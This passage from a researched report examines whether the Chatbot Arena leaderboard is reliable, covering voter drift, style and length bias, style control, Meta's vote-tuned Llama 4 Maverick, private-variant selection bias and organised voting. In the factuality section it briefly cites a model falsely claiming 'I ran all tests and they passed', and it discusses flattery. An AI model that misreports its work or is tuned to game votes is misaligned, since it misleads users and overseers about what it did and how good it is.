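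The live leaderboard has about 160 times as many votes as the data release used in these experiments, but a new leader may have only a few thousand of them, so the larger total helps less at the top. A buyer who picks the top model probably expects it to stay ahead on other tasks, as MIT News notes in its report on Huang and colleagues' work. A lead that disappears when a few votes are removed gives little reason to expect this.

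### Rising standards

A ranking can also go out of date because the voters change. When people complain that a chatbot has got worse, the company may have altered it, or users may have come to expect more. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 to separate these explanations. They kept only battles between models that stayed the same, either dated versions from a company or models with fixed, published weights, and excluded 23 names that could refer to a changing model. That left 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

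They then compared each pair only with itself:

chance of "both are bad" = usual level for the pair + β × months since May 2023

The usual level accounts for any lasting characteristics of the two models, including how often both answer badly, so β measures how verdicts on the same two models changed. β was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. On average, "both are bad" made up 17.1% of votes. In 2024, which supplied 92% of the votes, β was 1.91 points. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both years to compare directly, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

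The relative verdicts were steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes for A or B had a trend of 0.00 points a month, with a margin of error of 1.9 points either way over the whole period, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. In 2023, when the site had few votes on a small set of models, the stronger model's share fell as much as 9.4 points below its starting level and settled only in December. The evidence for steady relative verdicts therefore covers less than eight months.

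Rising standards can shrink the gap between two models' ratings even when the stronger model keeps the same share of decisive votes. Suppose a pair starts with 44 votes for the stronger model, 22 for the weaker one, 19 ties and 15 votes for "both are bad". After voters' standards rise, the counts are 34, 17, 19 and 30. The stronger model wins two-thirds of the decisive votes both times. But Arena's standard method counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model, so if this pair alone determined the ratings, the stronger model's lead would fall from 78 points to 60. On the leaderboard that excludes ties, its lead would stay at 120 points.

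### Whether the voters really changed

People might also have judged unchanged models more harshly because prompts got harder, companies ran the models differently or the site changed. Chen and colleagues tested each possibility.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Same, adjusted for the prompt's language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 |
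| Easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between major changes to the voting page | 2.61 |
| Within periods between any changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair more than a month apart | 2.30 |
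| First votes only, by the voter's month of arrival | 1.25 |

The check on prompts is the least conclusive because the records contain no text, only details such as language, length and difficulty labels. Details about the prompt and the conversation explained just 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair, so people may have asked for harder things in ways the labels missed. The rise on easy prompts makes that less likely to be the full explanation.

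A company can change a model's instructions or limit the length of its answers without changing its weights. Chen and colleagues reasoned that such changes would usually affect how much the model wrote, so they repeated the analysis with models whose answers had stayed about the same length. The rise in "both are bad" votes was smaller but still clear. They also checked whether changes to the site could explain the rise, using its software history, which lists 56 changes to the voting page. The share of "both are bad" votes kept rising between these changes, and it jumped no more at the major ones than on other dates chosen for comparison.

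Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters for at least a month and found that the same people became harsher over time, so harsher newcomers can't be the only cause of the rise. Later newcomers were also stricter, with "both are bad" more often their first vote. Seeing a strong model in one battle did not make people harsher in the next, which fits a standard that rises slowly. People may have come to demand more, or they may have learned to notice more faults, and we can't tell which from the votes.

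However, a "voter" in these records is a network address. Many people in an office may share one address, and one person may vote from several. Some voters who seemed to grow stricter may therefore have been different people sharing an address, and some apparent newcomers may have voted before from another address.

Chen and colleagues also showed how to correct for the rise. To adjust the verdicts on one model, they measured the monthly change in "both are bad" on all the unchanged pairs that did not include it, and subtracted that change. If rejections rose by 7 points for the model and by 6 points for the other pairs, 1 point would remain. They tried this on 18 models with plenty of votes. Before the correction, rejections had risen significantly for 17 of them, and the average rise was 1.40 points a month. Afterwards it was 0.19. The correction removes any change that affects all models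 alike, including the effect of harder prompts, so a platform can apply it without knowing the cause, but its success does not itself prove that the voters changed.

The models on the site improved so much during the study that a typical one from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet voters chose "both are bad" in 20.6% of all battles in the final month, compared with 19.4% in the first. Better models are a natural explanation for higher standards, but they improved so steadily that Chen and colleagues could not separate their effect from that of anything else that grew over the same months. The data end in August 2024, so they can't show whether standards have kept rising.

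### Which uses of the ranking survive

The broad order of the models holds across people, tasks and time, so a buyer can use the ranking to draw up a shortlist. A handful of votes won't reverse a lead of 100 points. But the ranking is a poor guide to the best model on the shortlist, because a few votes, a new competitor or a different mix of languages can reorder models with nearly equal scores.

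A company whose staff write in Polish or work mainly with data should give more weight to votes on similar prompts. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose the kinds of prompt that matter to them and see how the ranking changes. These narrower rankings use fewer votes, so their margins of error are wider.

For comparisons over time, the order of two unchanged models is more reliable than the point gap between them. A developer that sees "both are bad" votes rising for its model should check whether they are also rising for other unchanged models before concluding that its model has got worse.

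## What wins votes: accuracy, length, formatting and tone

The second premise is that votes reward better answers. Voters never tell Arena why they chose an answer, so researchers have had to infer the reasons. Some have asked other people to judge the same answers more carefully, and others have looked for features that winning answers share.

Random voting mistakes bring models' ratings closer together, but mistakes that all favour the same kind of answer can reverse the models' order. Suppose model A gives the better answer in 60% of its battles with model B, but a quarter of the voters click at random. A then wins 57.5% of the votes, and its rating lead shrinks from 70 points to 53. If that quarter instead always chose the longer answer, and B always wrote more, A would win only 45% and B would rank first.

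### Voters and fact-checkers

Chiang and colleagues had graduate students, whom they call experts, judge 160 randomly chosen battles between GPT-4 Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The students did not see the models' names. They checked facts with outside resources such as a search engine and spent an average of three to five minutes on each battle.

The experts agreed with the voters in 72.8% to 83.1% of battles and with each other in 79.4% to 89.8%. Experts disagreed with each other mostly on prompts with no single right answer. Chiang and colleagues attributed the remaining gap mainly to voters missing errors, and concluded that the votes were of decent quality.

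However, when one model is much stronger, two people can agree often without noticing the same things. Voters chose GPT-4 Turbo in 81.2% of its battles with Llama, and the first expert chose it in 89.4%. If both had spread those choices over the battles at random, they would have agreed 74.6% of the time, compared with the 72.8% actually observed. The same calculation for the other pairs gives the chance figures below, which are approximate because they assume that every verdict named a winner.

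| Who agreed | Llama battles: actual | Llama battles: by chance | GPT-3.5 battles: actual | GPT-3.5 battles: by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and first expert | 72.8% | 74.6% | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| Voters and second expert | 77.8% | 73.0% | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79.1% | 79.4% | 75.6% |

Even if each figure is based on all 160 battles, an agreement rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 7 points. Only one of the four figures for voters is clearly above chance.

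The study shows that voters and experts preferred the same model overall, and that the experts preferred it more strongly. The experts' verdicts would put GPT-4 Turbo 329 and 370 points above Llama, compared with 254 points for the voters. Random mistakes by voters would produce this pattern. But the study didn't compare nearly equal models, which are what a buyer with a shortlist has to choose between. Voters have also become more willing to reject both answers since then, so they may now catch more errors.

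Surge AI, a company that supplies AI developers with human feedback, judged Arena votes much more harshly, disagreeing with 52% of the 500 it examined. In one case, the voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though the rectangular pan has nearly twice the area. In another, the winning answer put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene, while the losing answer had it right.

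If every vote and review named a winner, a coin toss would have matched Surge's reviewers about as often as the voters did. But Surge doesn't explain how it picked the 500 votes, who reviewed them, how it treated ties or whether the reviewers knew which answer had won. It also has a stake in the result, because it sells expert evaluation, which competes with Arena's crowd. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* describes Surge's public benchmarks as a way to help sell its research, data and evaluation products. The two examples show that some voters miss plain errors, but the 52% figure is too poorly documented to show how often.

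Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, ran a more controlled test. They had crowd workers, experts and language models compare machine-written answers with deliberate flaws, which let them see how each kind of flaw affected the judgments. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

### Length and formatting

Longer answers win more often. Scale AI runs a rival leaderboard inside its chat application, where users occasionally compare the model they are talking to with another, both unnamed. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that an answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. A token is a word or part of one, so 2,000 tokens is several pages.

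Scale AI's users also favoured richer formatting. OpenAI's o3, which did not format its answers consistently, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI adjusted for formatting alone. More surprisingly, users favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a wait as a sign of careful thought, but says something else about slow models could explain the pattern.

In a personal analysis of Arena data, Liu (2026) tested how well style alone could predict a vote. He measured 11 features of the answers in 98,000 battles, including word count, bold text, bullet points and paragraphs, and fitted a formula that took no account of the answers' meaning. Given one battle that a model had won and one that it had lost, the formula gave the win the higher score 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

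Much of that could come from strong models that also write at length, so Liu looked separately at models whose overall win rates were within 5 percentage points of each other. For these models, the figure fell to 58.5%, and word count lost most of its influence. Predictions based on the models' records were right only 53% of the time. But Liu had selected battles between models with nearly identical records, so those records could hardly help to predict the winner, and 58.5% is not far above guessing. The comparison therefore can't support his conclusion that the top of the leaderboard has become a "beauty pageant".

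### How style control works

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked above larger models that many users thought were better. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined the model's battles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that it likely did well because of its distinctive style of lists and line breaks, and because Claude refused a few too many requests.

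That August, LMSYS introduced style control. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, a program first counts the tokens, headings, bold passages and lists in each answer. It then calculates the difference between the two answers for each feature, as a share of their total:

difference = (count in A − count in B) / (count in A + count in B)

Dividing by the total makes 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer than in a long one. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02. The program then puts the four differences on a common scale and adds them to the Bradley-Terry formula:

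log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + a × length + b × lists + c × headings + d × bold

The program estimates the models' strengths and the four coefficients, a to d, together. It can separate them because the difference in length between two models' answers varies from battle to battle. Suppose A usually writes more than B and wins 60% of their battles, but only 54% when their answers are equally long. The gap between those win rates would count as an effect of length, and A's lead would fall from 70 points to 28. In practice the program uses every battle to estimate a single effect of length for all models.

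LMSYS ran the calculation with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone.

| Feature | Coefficient with all four | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | |

Length matters by far the most. One extra unit of length on the common scale gives a model a 56% chance of beating an otherwise equal rival, equivalent to a 43-point lead. One extra unit of lists is equivalent to a lead of about 5 points.

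The coefficient for lists more than triples when the formula leaves out length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so without a term for length, the coefficient for lists also reflects the effect of length. The coefficient for length could likewise reflect the effects of accuracy or completeness, because the formula has no term for either.

The adjustment changed the ranking considerably. These are the ranks before and after, under the rule that let models share a place.

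| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 | 2 → 5 | 2 → 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 → 11 | 11 → 7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

The two small models fell furthest, which is consistent with the suspicion that their style had raised their rankings. The version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT ranked first on both lists, so style alone did not explain its position.

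Style control began as an option and is now the usual way to view the text ranking. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, labels the style-controlled ranking of 28 October 2026 as the default view. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the adjustment. According to its changelog, Arena made unadjusted ratings the default for search in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the coefficients for ordinary chat, which estimate how style affects votes, were "fairly stable" over time.

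### Whether the adjustment removes too much

A longer answer is often longer because it contains something useful. The payroll clerk in the first section voted for the answer with a worked example, which made it possible to check the formula. Style control would attribute part of that win to length. When LMSYS introduced the method, it warned that explaining the reasoning behind an answer can make the answer both longer and better, and that the two effects can't be separated using the votes alone.

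A model that refuses a request usually does so in a sentence or two, and it loses the vote because it didn't help. Since the refusal is also shorter than the winning answer, the formula may attribute part of the loss to style rather than to the failure to answer.

Formatting can be part of an answer's quality. Someone reading instructions on a phone while repairing a boiler needs numbered steps more than an elegant paragraph. When Arena introduced its factuality ranking in 2026, it wrote that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", because communicating well is essential in chat. It worried more that a polished answer might hide errors.

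The adjustment can also remove too little. It counts headings whether or not they help, and it doesn't measure jokes, warmth or confidence. It also uses one average preference for all voters, although they differ in how much they like length and tables.

LMSYS hoped to settle some of these questions with randomised trials. If voters saw the same content in randomly assigned layouts, any difference in their votes would have to come from the layout. Without such trials, the adjusted ranking is an estimate of how models would rank if all answers looked alike, and the adjustment may also remove some differences in substance.

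Comparing the two lists can still help a buyer. If staff will read answers as the model writes them, the unadjusted ranking is closer to their experience. If the company will reformat the answers with software or instruct the model to keep them short, the adjusted ranking is more relevant. A model that ranks high on only one list needs a closer look.

### Tone and flattery

In April 2025, LMArena tested whether an answer's tone also affected votes. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Connor Chen, Chiang and colleagues had a language model sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and counted the emojis. The simple win rates suggested that voters liked enthusiasm. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%.

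Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Connor Chen and colleagues think this comes from people who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and prefer the harsher answer because it follows their request.

Those win rates overstate the effect of tone, because an enthusiastic model may also be better in other ways. When the researchers added tone and emojis to the style-control formula, the largest tone coefficient was −0.043, for negative answers, compared with 0.238 for length. The coefficient was 0.029 for very positive answers and practically zero (−0.004) for emojis, although Surge lists emojis among the easiest ways to climb the leaderboard. Adding these terms still lowered the rankings of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised that of the more restrained Claude 3.7.

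A flattering answer praises a user's business plan or agrees with whatever the user seems to believe, whereas a cheerful one can still say the plan won't work. Liu included a score for flattery among his 11 features and found no detectable link to winning (p = 0.72). This is only weak evidence that flattery doesn't win votes. A score calculated from an answer's wording can pick up obvious compliments, but recognising that a model has agreed with a mistake requires knowing what the user believed and whether it was true.

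### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta supplied the clearest example of a model tuned for votes. When it released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena rating of 1417, which put the model second, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the small print, as The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported, the model on LMArena was an "experimental chat version" that was "optimized for conversationality" and differed from the public release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents that this was part of a wider practice, in which Meta tested 27 private variants before the launch.

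LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. In these battles, the model consistently gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emojis, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In an example from Surge, someone asked for the time and got bulleted options and bold text instead of a simple answer.

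LMArena also put the released version on the site. By 12 April it ranked 32nd, 30 places below the experimental one.

Style control would not have prevented the problem, because it lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth. Most of that version's advantage must have come from something other than length and formatting. Tone probably contributed, since the version fell again when Connor Chen and colleagues adjusted for it. Meta may also have made the answers better in ways that people rightly valued, but outsiders could not run that version on their own tests to find out. The developer Simon Willison told The Verge that he couldn't even use the model that had received the high score.

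The thirty-place difference in rank may exaggerate the difference in quality. The Decoder pointed out that many models had nearly equal scores, and that the widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked below the older Qwen 2.5. On a set of seven standard tests by Artificial Analysis, Maverick scored 49 points, one fewer than GPT-4o. The case shows that tuning for conversation can raise a model's rank dramatically, but the lower rank isn't necessarily an accurate measure of its quality either.

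LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and promised to update its policies (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta's spokesperson answered that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". The Verge noted that Meta had not explicitly broken the rules. Under Arena's stricter policy of April 2026, a developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released model differs.

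### The factuality leaderboard

Style control estimates the harm from presentation indirectly, by measuring how much presentation influences votes. In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking based on checking answers directly for errors. It covers text and search, and visitors have to switch it on.

Arena starts with a random sample of battles. A program splits each answer into claims and keeps those that a web search could confirm or refute, such as the current president's age, but not whether the president is doing a good job. AI agents then search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims whose truth it has already established.

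The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a bigger gap counts as a stronger win. Arena has separate rules for answers that make no checkable claims:

| Checkable claims | Result |
|---|---|
| Both answers make them | The more accurate answer wins |
| One answer makes them, and they are true on the whole | Tie |
| One answer makes them, and they are false on the whole | The other answer wins |
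| Neither answer makes them | No factual comparison |

A model therefore never loses the factual comparison for what it leaves out, and could get a perfect record by refusing every request. For this reason, Arena fits one set of ratings to both the votes and the factual results, giving the votes a weight of 75% and the factual results 25%.

Suppose model A wins 60% of the votes against model B but only 30% of the factual comparisons. With factual comparisons weighted at 25%, A's combined result is 52.5%, which cuts its lead from 70 rating points to 17. A would fall behind only if it won less than 20% of the factual comparisons. In this example, A stays ahead despite being wrong more often than B, although Arena says the 25% weight makes it essentially impossible for an inaccurate model to come first.

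By the launch, Arena had labelled more than 2 million claims, over 1.3 million of them from about 130,000 text battles. Text answers contained five checkable claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true, which means roughly two false claims for every three answers. Models with search tools made nearly ten claims per answer, of which 89% were true. Arena admits that its checking is "very pedantic", so some of these errors would not matter to most users.

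Most of the models voters liked best lost points as Arena gave accuracy more weight. OpenAI's and xAI's models generally rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. The most accurate Gemini models were still those in the 2.5 series, although voters preferred newer ones. Only OpenAI's models had steadily become more accurate as they became more popular.

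Across all the models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between the votes and accuracy. This is the most direct evidence against the second premise, because it comes from many models and the same kind of prompts that produce the ranking. Voters may still be rewarding other qualities that matter, since an accurate answer can miss the point of the question and a thorough one can be useful despite a wrong date.

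The check also misses errors that no web page could refute. The payroll formula that wrongly deducted $240 from a colleague's pay came with a correct worked example, and a search would probably find nothing wrong with it. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* gives another example of a model that says "I ran all tests and they passed" when it ran none, which only someone with access to the work could catch.

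Arena found that accuracy also varied slightly by field, with models most accurate in mathematics and least accurate on legal and government questions. A law firm has good reason to turn on the factuality ranking and to check for itself whether the citations in an answer exist.

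## How developers and organised voters can shift the ranking

The third premise is that neither developers nor organised voters shift the result, but a developer can shift it without breaking any rule. Arena lets companies test unreleased versions of a model, called private variants, on the site under code names. The company sees how each variant scored and chooses which one to release, and only that one gets a public rating under its real name. It may have scored highest because it was the best variant, because it was lucky, or both.

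### Why the highest of many scores is too high

If a company enters ten copies of the same model, their ratings will differ by chance because each copy gets different prompts and voters. If each rating has a typical random error of 10 points, the highest of the ten will on average be about 15 points above the model's true rating. Any one rating is as likely to be too low as too high, but a company that keeps only the highest will nearly always end up with one that is too high, an effect called selection bias.

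Judging by the intervals in Arena's November 2026 table, a random error of 10 points (a 95% interval of about ±20) is realistic for a model with 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place on the leaderboard, and the error is about half as large after 4,000 votes.

| Identical copies tested | Average excess in the highest rating, 1,000 votes each | Average excess, 4,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
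| 10 | 15 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 11 points |

A company that tests ten copies can therefore overtake a rival whose model is really 10 points better, if the rival tests only one. If both companies test ten, the excesses in their scores roughly cancel out. Testing distorts the ranking most when some companies test many more variants than others.

In practice variants differ, so choosing the top scorer usually brings a real gain as well. If the variants' true ratings also vary by about 10 points, the top scorer of ten will score about 22 points above the average variant. Half of that gain will be real, and the other half will be luck, which gradually shrinks as new votes come in. A winner with 1,000 votes from testing and 9,000 from after its release would keep its real 11 points but only about one point of luck.

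However, a "real" advantage here means only that voters like the variant more. A company could choose the friendliest of 27 equally capable variants, and that variant would keep its advantage no matter how many new votes were collected.

### Private variants before Llama 4

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Shivalika Singh, Sara Hooker and colleagues, investigated how companies were using this freedom. It combined data from several sources, covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models was getting few battles.

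Arena removes private variants from the data it publishes. To find them, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They found 27 variants from Meta, all tested in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images. The start-up Reka had one variant and university laboratories had none. Models sometimes misidentify their developer, so these counts are approximate.

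The researchers also noticed how quickly the top-ranked model changed. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model on 20 November and another Google model the next day. They thought Google was unlikely to have retaken first place so quickly without testing several variants at once.

To measure the benefit of multiple entries, the researchers submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling the organisers that the copies were identical. One got a rating of 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B got 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

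LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. Each interval was about ± 21 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 17. But selection bias comes from this kind of chance difference. A company that released the higher-scoring copy would start with a rating about 8 points above the average of the two. The 38-point gap between the larger models is slightly more than chance would usually produce, so voters may really have preferred one of them.

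### How large the advantage is

Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing many variants. They report in one place that testing ten variants raises the highest score by about 100 points, but in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. Testing more variants should increase the gain, so these figures can't both describe the same simulation.

LMArena objected that the original plot had nothing to do with Arena's data, because the researchers had chosen the spread of the scores arbitrarily. The spread does determine the size of the gain. Gaining 100 points from ten variants requires scores that typically vary by 65 points, while gaining 50 points from 20 variants requires scores that typically vary by 27. Neither figure measures how much companies gained.

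LMArena put the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it falls to zero as new votes arrive. The estimate is plausible, since the intervals in the November 2026 table would give about 13 points for the same case. An error of this size hardly matters between models whose scores are far apart, but it can matter near the top, where only 34 points separated first and fifteenth place that month.

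The estimate covers only gains from luck. LMArena argued that any larger gain must come from real improvements, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best models. This defence is fair if votes reward better answers, but it can't be used as evidence that they do, because it assumes it.

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, thought LMArena's first public replies had missed the main point, which was that a company sees its private scores before deciding which model to release. LMArena had said that it publishes a score only for the released model. Willison wanted a footnote beside the top model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and all their scores, so that readers could see whether the whole family did well or one variant stood out.

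LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that in March 2024 it had published its rules for testing unreleased models, and that every developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. Large laboratories submit more, it said, because they build more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, including image models, and it said this was two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

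This answers the charge that LMArena refused smaller developers, but not the charge that those developers didn't know what they could ask for. In the same reply, LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear. Even if everyone has the same permission, some developers will use it less than others, because a university group with one model has nothing else to enter.

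### Who receives the data

A battle gives a developer the visitor's prompt as well as a vote, because the prompt goes to the developer's servers. Singh and colleagues estimated each company's share of these prompts from how often its models appeared in battles.

| Developer or group | Estimated share of the data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All proprietary models, including those from OpenAI and Google | 61.4% |
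| 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

Each prompt goes to two models, so a company whose models make up a fifth of all appearances could have seen up to two-fifths of the prompts.

LMArena objected to an estimate of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. Most of the difference arises because the lower estimate counts only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models raises it to 38.6%.

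Private variants explain part of the inequality, because each one collects its own prompts. The site also showed some models much more often than others. Singh and colleagues observed a single model from Google or OpenAI in up to 34% of a day's battles, but one from Reka in at most 3.3%. A company that runs its own model also receives every prompt sent to the model, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data.

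LMArena said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors enjoy the site more when it does. Its policy at the time (LMArena, 2025) gave a new model five times the usual weight in the draw until it had 3,000 votes, and gave the top ten models three times the usual weight. These rules don't name any company, but they send the most data to companies that already have strong models and release new ones often.

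### Whether the data raises a model's rank

Developers could use the prompts to train for the leaderboard. To test how much this might help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, changing only the proportion of Arena data. They then compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, an automated test of 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
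|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the knowledge score fell slightly. We would expect this if the model had learned to write preferred answers to prompts like Arena's without learning much else.

LMArena replied that the experiment involved no human votes. GPT-4o chose the winners, using 500 fixed prompts rather than prompts from the live site. The paper's headline gain of 112% is therefore a relative increase in win rate on an automated test, and does not measure how many rating points a model would gain on Arena.

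Arena itself has now provided better evidence, although for images rather than text. In October 2026, it reported that it had trained an image model, FLUX.2-dev, using 5 million votes from its own site, and that the model then reached second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard. The training also used explicit scoring criteria, so the votes may not fully explain the result. But unlike the Arena-Hard experiment, this one measured the model's ranking by human votes. Something similar is probably possible with text.

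Prompts on the site also repeat, which makes old data more useful to a developer. In about 197,000 single-exchange conversations that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025, removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by an average of 20%. Of December's prompts, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Arena's limit on votes from repeated prompts should now make memorising them less useful, but a developer can still learn what visitors usually ask and which answers they like.

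An advantage gained through training persists as new votes arrive, unlike a lucky score, because the model has become better at winning votes. A statistical correction can't remove it. Only a comparison with another measure of quality can show whether the model has improved at anything else.

### Models that disappear

Chatbot Arena's public code listed 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues found 205 that the site had "silently" retired by reducing their chance of appearing to almost zero. There were only 243 models in all, so the two groups must overlap, and fewer than 205 models disappeared without notice. The site retired 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones.

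Once a model is retired, its developer stops getting data from it. Its rating can also become misleading if visitors start asking for different things. Singh and colleagues illustrated this with four imaginary models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but 20% on the second. When D was retired before the second task became common, its rating still reflected the first task, at which it was weak, and the order of all four models changed.

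The share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A multilingual model that the site retired early would have had little chance to benefit from this change. But the imaginary models in the example had unusually lopsided strengths, so we can't use the example to estimate how far off real ratings are.

Retiring too many models could also break the chains of comparisons that link old models to new ones. The program can place all the models on one scale only if, however you divide them into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. Singh and colleagues got a wrong order from a simulation with too few links, but they did not show that the chains in Arena's own data had broken.

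LMArena accepted part of this criticism and promised to mark retired models clearly. Its reply did not dispute the count of 205.

### The rules in late 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy as of late October 2026, adopts some of the changes Singh and colleagues recommended but omits those that would restrict developers most.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in late 2026 |
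|---|---|
| Publish the score of every private variant | Arena shares the results privately with the developer |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | The only stated limit is the system's capacity |
| Retire equal proportions of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Choose pairs to reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have an equal chance, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list of models retired from battles |

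Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena will publish the score. But a developer can withdraw an unreleased variant at any time, so these rules don't prevent it from hiding a bad score before choosing which variant to release.

Arena has changed how it treats the resulting bias. In May 2025, LMArena labelled a score "provisional" only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and removed the label after 2,000 new votes. Now any model that a developer tested anonymously before release carries a "preliminary" score until it has "enough" new votes. The label now covers more models, but Arena no longer specifies how many votes are needed to remove it.

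A buyer can avoid most of the luck in a new model's score by waiting until the label disappears. The label doesn't show how many variants the developer tested, or whether it trained the model on Arena's prompts.

Up to 80% of battles could also include an unreleased model, because Arena's policy guarantees only that at least 20% of battles are between public models and that every battle includes at least one. Arena shares conversation data from tests of unreleased models with their developers.

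### Organised voting

People who want a particular model to win can also try to vote for it repeatedly. Several groups of researchers have shown that this is feasible, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* cites work in which it was cheap. Hiding the models' names protects the ranking only as long as voters can't tell which model wrote an answer. Singh and colleagues add that Arena told companies when testing would begin and which code names their models would have, which might make manipulation easier.

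Organised voters would find it much easier to swap the ranks of two nearly equal models than to give one a clear lead. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that changing an order by more than the margins of error took, on average, 13 times as many altered votes as simply changing it.

LMArena said in 2025 that it defended its ranking by using commercial tools to block automated traffic, limiting daily votes from each network address, filtering out low-quality data and looking for statistically abnormal voters. It also delayed publishing new results so that staff could deal with problems first. The company planned to add optional accounts and more statistical checks.

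Outsiders can't easily test how well these defences work. Arena removes suspicious votes before releasing data, so researchers don't see the attempts it caught. Singh and colleagues left manipulation out of their analysis because they didn't have the original records. The research shows that the ranking can be attacked in principle, but not that anyone has changed the public order this way.

### Selling evaluations to the companies on the list

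Arena depends financially on some of the companies whose models it ranks. In September 2025 it launched a paid service called AI Evaluations, whose customers include model developers and businesses that use their models. Arena says customers get detailed evaluations based on visitors' feedback, samples of that feedback and guaranteed delivery times.

Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that the service's annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026. Arena would earn that much in a year if sales continued at the same pace. Customers pay by usage, so Arena earns more when they order more evaluations. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* reported that investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026, when its annualised revenue was $30 million, and at $3.1 billion in October.

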